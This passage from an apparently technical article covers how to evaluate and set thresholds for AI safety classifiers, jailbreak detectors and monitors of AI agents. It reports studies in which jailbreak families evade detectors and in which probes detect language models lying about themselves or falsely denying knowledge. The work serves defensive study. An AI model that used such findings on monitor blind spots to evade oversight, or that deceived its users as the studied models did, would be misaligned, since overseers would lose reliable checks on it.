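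A partial AUC is still an average, so it can hide differences within its range. Only about 11% of A's partial AUC comes from FPRs below 1%, although those FPRs make up a fifth of the range. Comparing curves by area rather than at a single point can also change the conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a comparison of how well someone read CT scans with and without the patients' clinical histories. The two curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10%, but their partial areas from 0 to 10% did not.

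A logarithmic FPR axis makes the left end of the ROC curve visible. On a linear plot 10 centimetres wide, all the FPRs below 1% fit into the first millimetre. On a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%, the same FPRs take up half the width. *PSA* recommends a logarithmic scale for the TPR too. This suits privacy attacks, where the difference between a TPR of 0.1% and 1% matters, but it puts 90% and 99% very close together, so a linear TPR axis is probably better for a safety classifier.

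### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (another name for TPR) as the threshold changes. Many researchers prefer it to the ROC curve when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead readers about a classifier's reliability on such data, because people misinterpret specificity (1 minus the FPR). In the example with one harmful prompt in 1,000, more than nine flags in ten were wrong even though specificity was 99%.

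Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that this criticism rests on a misunderstanding of how the two plots differ, and that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance. Both sides have a point. A precision-recall curve shows directly how many false alarms come with each correct flag, but only at the prevalence of the test data. An ROC curve doesn't depend on prevalence, so readers have to work out the precision themselves.

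McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show exactly how the areas under the two curves are related. If $t$ is the score of a random harmful item and $\text{flag}(t)$ is the share of all items that score above $t$, then

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - E[\text{FPR}(t)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,E\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\text{flag}(t)}\right]$$

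Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds, where the classifier flags few items, whereas the AUC weights all false positives equally.

The ten invented prompts from the first section show the effect. Their AUC is 0.84, and their average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, is 0.853. Swapping the scores of the Python question and the harassment request just below it raises the AUC by 0.04 and average precision by 0.050. Swapping the scores of the question about cleaners and the play script instead, which are lower down the list, also raises the AUC by 0.04 but raises average precision by only 0.024.

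McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter most, and that rare positives alone are no reason to prefer AUPRC. AUPRC's emphasis on high scores is useful when false alarms are the main concern, but it is the wrong emphasis when missed harm matters more, because the harmful items most likely to be missed have low scores.

They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, then repeatedly made random changes to the ranking and kept the version with the best AUPRC. AUC rose for the group with more positives but fell for the other. When they selected by AUC instead, AUC rose for both groups. A company that tuned one classifier by AUPRC on the combined traffic of several products might therefore neglect the products where harm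 is rarest.

A more basic problem for comparing datasets is that average precision depends on the proportion of prompts that are harmful. If each benign prompt among the ten appears nine times, average precision falls from 0.853 to 0.555, while the AUC stays at 0.84.

Researchers often average AUPRC over several benchmarks when they evaluate guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports average F1 and AUPRC over held-out benchmarks for LLaDA-Guard, the model it introduces, and for competing models. These averages are a fair way to compare guard models, since the models are all tested on the same mix of items, but not to compare the benchmarks.

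We can remove the effect of prevalence by calculating precision from each dataset's TPR and FPR at the same prevalence, ideally that of the expected traffic. With one harmful prompt in 1,000 and an FPR of 1%, precision is 3.6% on A and 0.7% on D. At equal prevalence, a higher ROC curve always means a higher precision-recall curve, because a lower FPR at the same recall means fewer false alarms for each correct flag.

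### Hand's objection and the reply

A deeper criticism of the AUC is that it weights the costs of errors differently for different classifiers. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, assumes that a miss costs $c$ and a false alarm costs $1-c$, and that users always choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. If we don't know $c$, we can average this lowest cost over the values we consider plausible. The AUC is equivalent to such an average, but the weight it gives each value of $c$ depends on the classifier's own scores.

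This happens because each threshold is the best one for some value of $c$, and the AUC in effect weights thresholds by how many items score near them. The weights therefore differ between classifiers with different score distributions. In Hand's example, two ROC curves both have an AUC of 0.75, but the case where misses and false alarms are equally costly gets a weight of about 0.7 for one curve and zero for the other. He considers this absurd, since the costs of errors depend on the application and not on the classifier.

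The same objection applies when we compare datasets. Suppose half of the items are harmful in both A and B, where B is the dataset with a $d'$ of 1. Cases in which neither error is more than twice as bad as the other get 17% of the weight in A's AUC and 46% in B's. The classifier is the same, but its scores for harmful and harmless items overlap more on B, so more items score near the thresholds that suit cases where the two errors are about equally bad.

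Hand proposes the H measure, which uses one fixed set of weights for all classifiers and by default gives the most weight to equal costs. It can rank two models differently from the AUC. For two models of bank customers, the AUCs were 0.567 and 0.591, but the H measures were 0.038 and 0.035. Both models were poor, so the disagreement has little practical importance here. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) later proposed default weights that vary with prevalence. These weights are the same for all classifiers on one dataset, but would again differ between datasets with different prevalences.

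Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold. Suppose instead that they set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen item, whatever the costs, and that all values of $c$ are equally likely. With equal numbers of harmful and benign items, the expected loss is then

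$$\text{loss} = \frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

for every classifier, so a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss. Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4, because many randomly chosen thresholds are bad ones.

Flach and colleagues also point out that the objection never applied to the AUC as a measure of ranking. The chance that a random harmful item outscores a random benign one has the same meaning for every classifier, which is enough to justify using the AUC to compare ranking quality. However, their assumption that thresholds are set at the scores of random items is hardly realistic for deployment, since such thresholds would flag an average of 29% of A's benign items. A team with an FPR budget of 1% would learn more from the TPR at that FPR than from either kind of average.

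### When the whole curve is the right measure

Some researchers study what information a model's internal state contains and don't propose a classifier to deploy. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes to detect lies by language models and tested them on four kinds of lies from an existing benchmark. They use the AUC as their main measure because they wanted to know how well the internal state separates lies from honest answers, without choosing a threshold. They accept that a deployed lie detector would need a strict FPR limit, because false alarms would penalise honest answers.

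The study also reports recall at a threshold of 0.5, which would be very misleading on its own. On one set of lies, in which models try to convince users of something false about themselves, a simple probe caught 90% of the lies but had an AUC of only 0.44. The bounds on AUC given earlier imply that it also flagged at least half of the honest answers.

The AUC can also reveal that a probe ranks examples backwards, which the TPR at a low FPR would miss. In another test, models falsely denied knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. The standard linear probe had AUCs of 0.14 and 0.13 at the two depths in the model that Moustafa and colleagues tried, so it usually gave lies lower scores than honest answers. Reversing the scores would give AUCs of 0.86 and 0.87. At an FPR of 1%, such a probe would probably catch almost no lies, but random scores would catch only 1%, and it would be hard to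 tell the two apart with a few hundred examples.

Even so, one probe's AUC doesn't measure everything the model's internal state contains. In the same test, probes trained on part of the test dataset had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.95. These probes read the model's state after a follow-up question about whether its answer was deceptive, so the comparison isn't exact. But the higher AUCs suggest that the original probe did poorly largely because of what it had learned to detect, and that the model's state did contain the information needed to detect the lies.

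## Can a better threshold be chosen, and does it carry over to new data?

A team with a limit on FPR can set its threshold from the scores of benign items. It could also weigh how harmful false positives and false negatives are, or maximise a measure such as F1 on labelled examples. These rules can give quite different thresholds for the same classifier, and any of them can fail if later traffic differs from the data used to set the threshold.

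### Rules for setting a threshold

To meet an FPR budget of $\alpha$, we score a sample of benign items and take the lowest threshold that flags at most a share $\alpha$ of them. With 1,000 benign prompts and a budget of 1%, that threshold is close to the tenth-highest score. The rule needs no harmful examples, which is convenient when attacks keep changing, but it does not guarantee that the classifier will catch any particular share of attacks.

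A threshold that flags 1% of one sample may flag more of the next. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, limits this risk with a stricter version of the rule. If the threshold is the highest of $n$ independent benign scores, the chance that the true FPR exceeds a limit $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 benign items for a limit of 5%, and 299 for a limit of 1%.

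With small samples, this caution greatly reduces detection. Setting the threshold at the highest of 59 benign scores gives an average FPR of only 1.7%, and at that FPR the classifier in our running example catches 45% of the harmful items in dataset A, compared with 64% at an FPR of 5%. One of Gao's four tests, on an AI agent that uses business software, had only 23 independent benign task templates, so no threshold qualified. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, and Gao rightly doesn't count this as an FPR of zero.

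Gao also warns against counting false alarms in the wrong units. Suppose a harmless task has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, about 40% of such tasks will raise at least one. A team that reviews whole tasks should therefore take the highest score within each harmless task and use those scores to set the threshold.

The second rule uses costs. Suppose a miss costs $c_M$, a false alarm costs $c_F$, and an item is harmful with probability $p$. Flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$ and passing it has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$, so flagging is cheaper when

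$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, we should flag items whose probability of being harmful is above 1/21, or 4.8%. This requires calibrated probabilities, and we need labelled harmful and benign items to check the calibration. The share of harmful items in that labelled set must match the traffic, or we have to correct for the difference. If 1% of traffic is harmful and scores are distributed as in dataset A, the threshold is a raw score of 1.80, where the FPR is 3.6%. If we calibrated on an evenly split dataset without correcting for the difference, the threshold would be −0.50 and we would flag 69% of benign traffic.

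A low average calibration error doesn't make the cost rule safe. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors on 60 documents containing hidden harmful instructions and 778 ordinary documents. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had an overall calibration error of only 0.06, but it gave the harmful documents an average probability of about 9%. Biswas treats this as severe miscalibration on attacks. The 9% average alone doesn't prove that, because a classifier that gave every document a probability of 7%, the share of harmful documents in the test, would be perfectly calibrated and would score the attacks even lower.

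The scores of the missed attacks, which averaged at most about 1%, are better evidence. A detector that can't tell such attacks from ordinary documents should give them a probability of 7%, which is enough to flag them at a threshold of 4.8%, but a score of 1% lets them through. This mistake barely raises the overall calibration error because so few of the documents are attacks.

The third rule is to try every threshold on labelled data and keep the one with the highest F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if the scores are calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest F1. On dataset A with an even split, the highest F1 is 0.84, so we would flag items with a probability above 0.42. At a prevalence of 1%, the highest F1 is 0.32 and the threshold is 0.16.

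If $F$ is the best F1, the cost rule gives the F1-maximising threshold of $F/2$ only when a miss costs $(2-F)/F$ times as much as a false alarm. That ratio is 1.4 on the even split and 5.2 at a prevalence of 1%. Maximising F1 therefore makes the relative cost of a miss depend on how well the classifier does, when it should depend on the application.

Lipton and colleagues prove that when a classifier's scores carry no information, flagging everything maximises the expected F1. They also point out that whether we flag an item depends on the other items in its batch. An item with a probability of 0.1 passes the threshold if it has the highest score in its batch, but not if the batch is large and all the others have a probability of 0.5, because the threshold is then about a third.

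The table applies the three rules to scores distributed as in dataset A, with a prevalence of 1%.

| Rule | Data needed | Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR budget of 1% | benign items | 2.33 | 1.0% | 37% |
| A miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm | calibrated probabilities at the right prevalence | 1.80 | 3.6% | 58% |
| Highest F1 | labelled items at the right prevalence | 2.47 | 0.7% | 32% |

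### FlexGuard's two rules

A platform that changes its definition of harm needs a new threshold even if its traffic stays the same. Ding and colleagues, whose benchmark has strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm, built a guard model called FlexGuard for this situation. It writes out its reasoning about a text, then gives the text a risk score from 0 to 100 that is meant to rise with severity.

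To train it, they had a larger language model score texts using a written rubric that divides the scale into five bands, from benign to extreme. They rescaled the scores so that texts labelled safe in the original datasets scored at most 40 and texts labelled unsafe scored at least 40. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate the reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning with a larger reward the closer its score was to the target.

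FlexGuard's first threshold rule comes from the rubric. The threshold is 20 for the strict definition, 40 for the moderate one and 60 for the loose one, so a platform needs no data to set it. The second rule uses the threshold with the best F1 on a small validation set labelled under the platform's own definition. The table gives F1 on the test set under both rules.

| Texts | Definition of harm | Rubric threshold | Validation threshold |
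|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | strict | 80.6% | 84.0% |
| Prompts | moderate | 83.6% | 83.1% |
| Prompts | loose | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| Responses | strict | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Responses | moderate | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Responses | loose | 77.0% | 82.4% |

Compared with the rubric thresholds, thresholds tuned on validation data raised the average by only about 1.5 points for prompts and 1.6 for responses. Most of the gain on responses came from the loose definition, and in two of the six rows the tuned thresholds did slightly worse. The small difference is encouraging for platforms without labelled data.

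With thresholds chosen on validation data, FlexGuard's average F1 was 4.5 points higher than the best competitor's on prompts and 2.5 points higher on responses. The benchmark may have favoured FlexGuard, because the rubrics behind its training scores also guided the benchmark's labelling. On older public benchmarks, FlexGuard's average F1 was 84.0% on prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard's in loose mode, and 88.3% on responses, compared with Qwen3Guard's 87.6%.

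Ding and colleagues also tuned thresholds for other guard models, including Llama Guard 3. Under the strict definition, tuning raised its F1 from 48.3% to 66.7% on prompts and from 59.4% to 66.7% on responses. Half of the items are harmful under that definition, so a classifier that flagged everything would also score 66.7%. The tuned threshold probably flags everything, as Lipton and colleagues' result would suggest for a classifier that ranks these items badly.

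Under the moderate definition, WildGuard's F1 on responses fell from 77.5% at the default threshold to 54.6% at a threshold chosen on validation data, even though the validation and test items came from the same benchmark. Overconfident scores may be the reason, because they make thresholds hard to tune.

### From curated prompts to real users

Teams often set an FPR threshold on whatever benign prompts they have to hand. Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether such thresholds still work on prompts written by real users. They studied four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals:

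- MTK compares the model's internal states for a prompt with those for 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious.
- GradSafe makes a similar comparison using gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal states.
- The fourth detector is a linear activation probe.

Their baseline was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. They ran all five on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, in versions with seven or eight billion parameters, against twelve families of published jailbreaks.

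They first set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. On 500 benign user prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's actual FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. Of the 20 combinations of detector and language model, 19 exceeded 5% on ToxicChat, and 19 exceeded it on WildChat.

Most of the combinations also had FPRs above the roughly 9% that chance could produce with only 200 prompts. The small sample was not the main cause of MTK's high FPRs, because thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower ones. A more likely reason for both MTK and the probe is that they had used other Dolly prompts as benign reference data, so Dolly prompts scored unusually low. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly.

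Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, separate from the 500 test prompts. The table shows the effect on the linear probe, with TPRs averaged over the twelve jailbreak families.

| Language model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
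| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The Dolly thresholds made the probe look far better at catching jailbreaks than it was within its false-positive budget. For Llama-2, the probe had an FPR of about 5% on Dolly and a TPR of about 95% on jailbreaks, but no single threshold gives both rates on real traffic.

The averages also hide large differences between families. After the reset, MTK had AUCs of 0.942 on Llama-2 and 0.918 on Llama-3 for one family, but TPRs of 11.4% and 0.2%. If the scores followed two normal distributions of equal spread, those AUCs would imply TPRs of about 73% and 55% at the measured FPRs. Eleven of the 16 pairs of internal detector and language model had at least one sizeable family with an AUC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20%.

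At a budget of 1%, no internal detector had an average TPR above 41.6%, although average AUCs reached 0.962. The perplexity baseline, whose average AUC was never above 0.60, caught every prompt in the family that MTK missed on three of the four language models, even at 1%. That family adds odd-looking text to its requests, which perplexity detects easily. The baseline did much worse on families written in fluent language.

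### When a new threshold can't help

Tehabsim and colleagues divide low TPRs into ranking failures and operating-point failures. For the attack family that MTK missed, HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had an AUC of 0.090, and the linear probe had 0.586. Both are ranking failures because the detectors score these attacks low compared with benign prompts in general. MTK's misses on Llama-2 and Llama-3 are operating-point failures because it ranks prompts well overall but scores the attacks below the threshold that the budget requires.

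The second name is a little misleading because it suggests a better operating point was available. A low TPR at a fixed FPR is a property of the ROC curve, so no other threshold within the FPR budget would catch more attacks. MTK does have a ranking problem at the left end of the curve, since more than 5% of benign prompts score higher than most of the attacks.

The AUC can still be high. For this family, the average share of benign prompts that outscore an attack, which is one minus the AUC, is 5.8% on Llama-2 and 8.2% on Llama-3. These shares are small enough for the AUCs to look good, but both are larger than the budget. If all the attacks have similar scores, a detector will catch almost none of them until the FPR reaches about that share, and almost all of them soon afterwards. This explains the steep curve on Llama-2 mentioned earlier, where the TPR rose from 11.4% to 100% between FPRs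 of 5.4% and 7.6%.

A team running MTK on Llama-2 could therefore catch the whole family by accepting an FPR of 7.6%. That may well be worth it, but the team would have to raise its FPR budget and know about the family first. The distinction between the two failures is still useful because it indicates how much the budget would have to grow, and for HiddenDetect on Llama-3, no acceptable budget would help.

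To catch more attacks within the same budget, a team has to change the scores. Tehabsim and colleagues did this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling the missed family and resetting the threshold. On Llama-3, the TPR for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, both fell, from 43.8% to 32.4% for the missed family and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the others.

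### When a new threshold does help

A misplaced threshold, by contrast, puts the FPR far from its target. Shire and Kim, who kept a probe's threshold fixed while updating the language model it reads, also tested resetting the threshold. They scored 1,000 stored benign prompts with the updated model and took a new quantile of those scores as the threshold, which needs no new labels. In all nine comparisons where they tried this, the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The table also gives the TPRs for the update mentioned earlier, which caused the largest rise in FPR.

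| | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 39.6% |
| After the update, old threshold | 15.1% | 79.1% |
| After the update, new threshold | about 1% | 35.1% |

At the same FPR, the probe was slightly worse after the update, though someone looking only at the TPR would have thought its detection rate had doubled. The new threshold corrected the excess false alarms, but the ROC curve again limits the TPR, to 35.1% at the resulting FPR.

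In another of their comparisons, the scores moved the other way. The FPR fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value and the TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A lower threshold would probably recover much of the lost detection, although the AUC alone is not enough to show that it would do so at an FPR of 1%.

The reset needs benign prompts that resemble the traffic. Using unlabelled traffic instead is risky. Shire and Kim tried keeping the threshold at the same rank among the scores of all prompts, benign and harmful. This worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the share rose to 5%, harmful prompts filled the top of the ranking and pushed the threshold up. On one of the two datasets, the TPR fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

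When many products rely on one classifier, resetting every threshold after each update is inconvenient. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) avoids this by converting each new version's scores so that a given score always corresponds to the same FPR. On held-out data, the actual FPR was within 2.3% of its target for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, so a target of 1% gave at most 1.023%. The method relies on benign traffic changing much more slowly than attacks do.

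That assumption can fail even within one benchmark. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm budget on 100 benign cases from AgentDojo, where AI agents meet malicious instructions in the output of their tools. On 75 cases built around other user tasks, the false-alarm rate was 18.7% for the activation monitor and 20.0% for a version that also used the visible text. Chance alone would produce a rate of at least 18.7% less than 0.2% of the time, so the new cases must have differed in some way that raised the scores.

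Resetting the threshold may not be enough if the new data also change how the classifier ranks texts. In *DACTYL*, a study of detectors for AI-written text, Thorat and Caines (2025) compared a conventionally trained classifier with one trained to rank AI texts above human ones. The conventional classifier did slightly better on student essays from their own dataset. On essays from elsewhere, it flagged 91.4% of the human texts and only 85.7% of the AI texts, while the ranking-trained classifier flagged 0.7% of the human texts and 84.2% of the AI texts. The conventional classifier was worse than guessing at that threshold, but its error rates there don't show whether another threshold would have worked.

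### Thresholds fitted to the test data

To compare rankings, researchers sometimes fit a separate threshold to each test dataset. This removes the effect of a bad default, but a user could not choose thresholds this way, because they have to set the threshold before the traffic arrives and usually have to apply the same one to everything.

If datasets A and B each have their own threshold, set to give an FPR of 5%, the classifier catches 64% of harmful items in A and 26% in B, an average of 45%. Suppose instead that a company's traffic is an equal mixture of the two, and the company can't tell which dataset a prompt comes from. It then has to use a single threshold, and the one that gives an overall FPR of 5% is 3.78. At that threshold, the classifier catches 4% of harmful items in A and 39% in B, an average of about 21%. Nearly all the false alarms come from B, where the FPR is 10%.

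The 45% average fairly describes what the scores allow within each dataset, but users would get it only if they could recognise each kind of traffic and had benign examples of both. The mixture loses half of that because the two groups of benign items have different scores, a problem that is hidden when each dataset has its own threshold.

*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial detector, applies one threshold to every dataset, as a user would. It chooses the threshold that maximises F1 with an overall FPR of at most 1%. It also finds the threshold that each dataset would need for an FPR of 1% and reports how widely these thresholds vary. It treats a small spread as evidence that the common threshold carries over.

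The spread is hard to interpret, though, because it depends on the scale of the scores. If an overconfident detector gives many benign prompts scores between 0.99 and 0.999, two thresholds in that range are at most 0.009 apart but could have very different FPRs. The FPR that the common threshold produces on each dataset doesn't have this problem.

Even a single threshold for all datasets can give overly favourable results if we used those datasets to choose it. To estimate how a classifier will perform for users, we have to set the threshold on data that would be available before deployment, keep it fixed, and measure both error rates on datasets we did not use to choose it.
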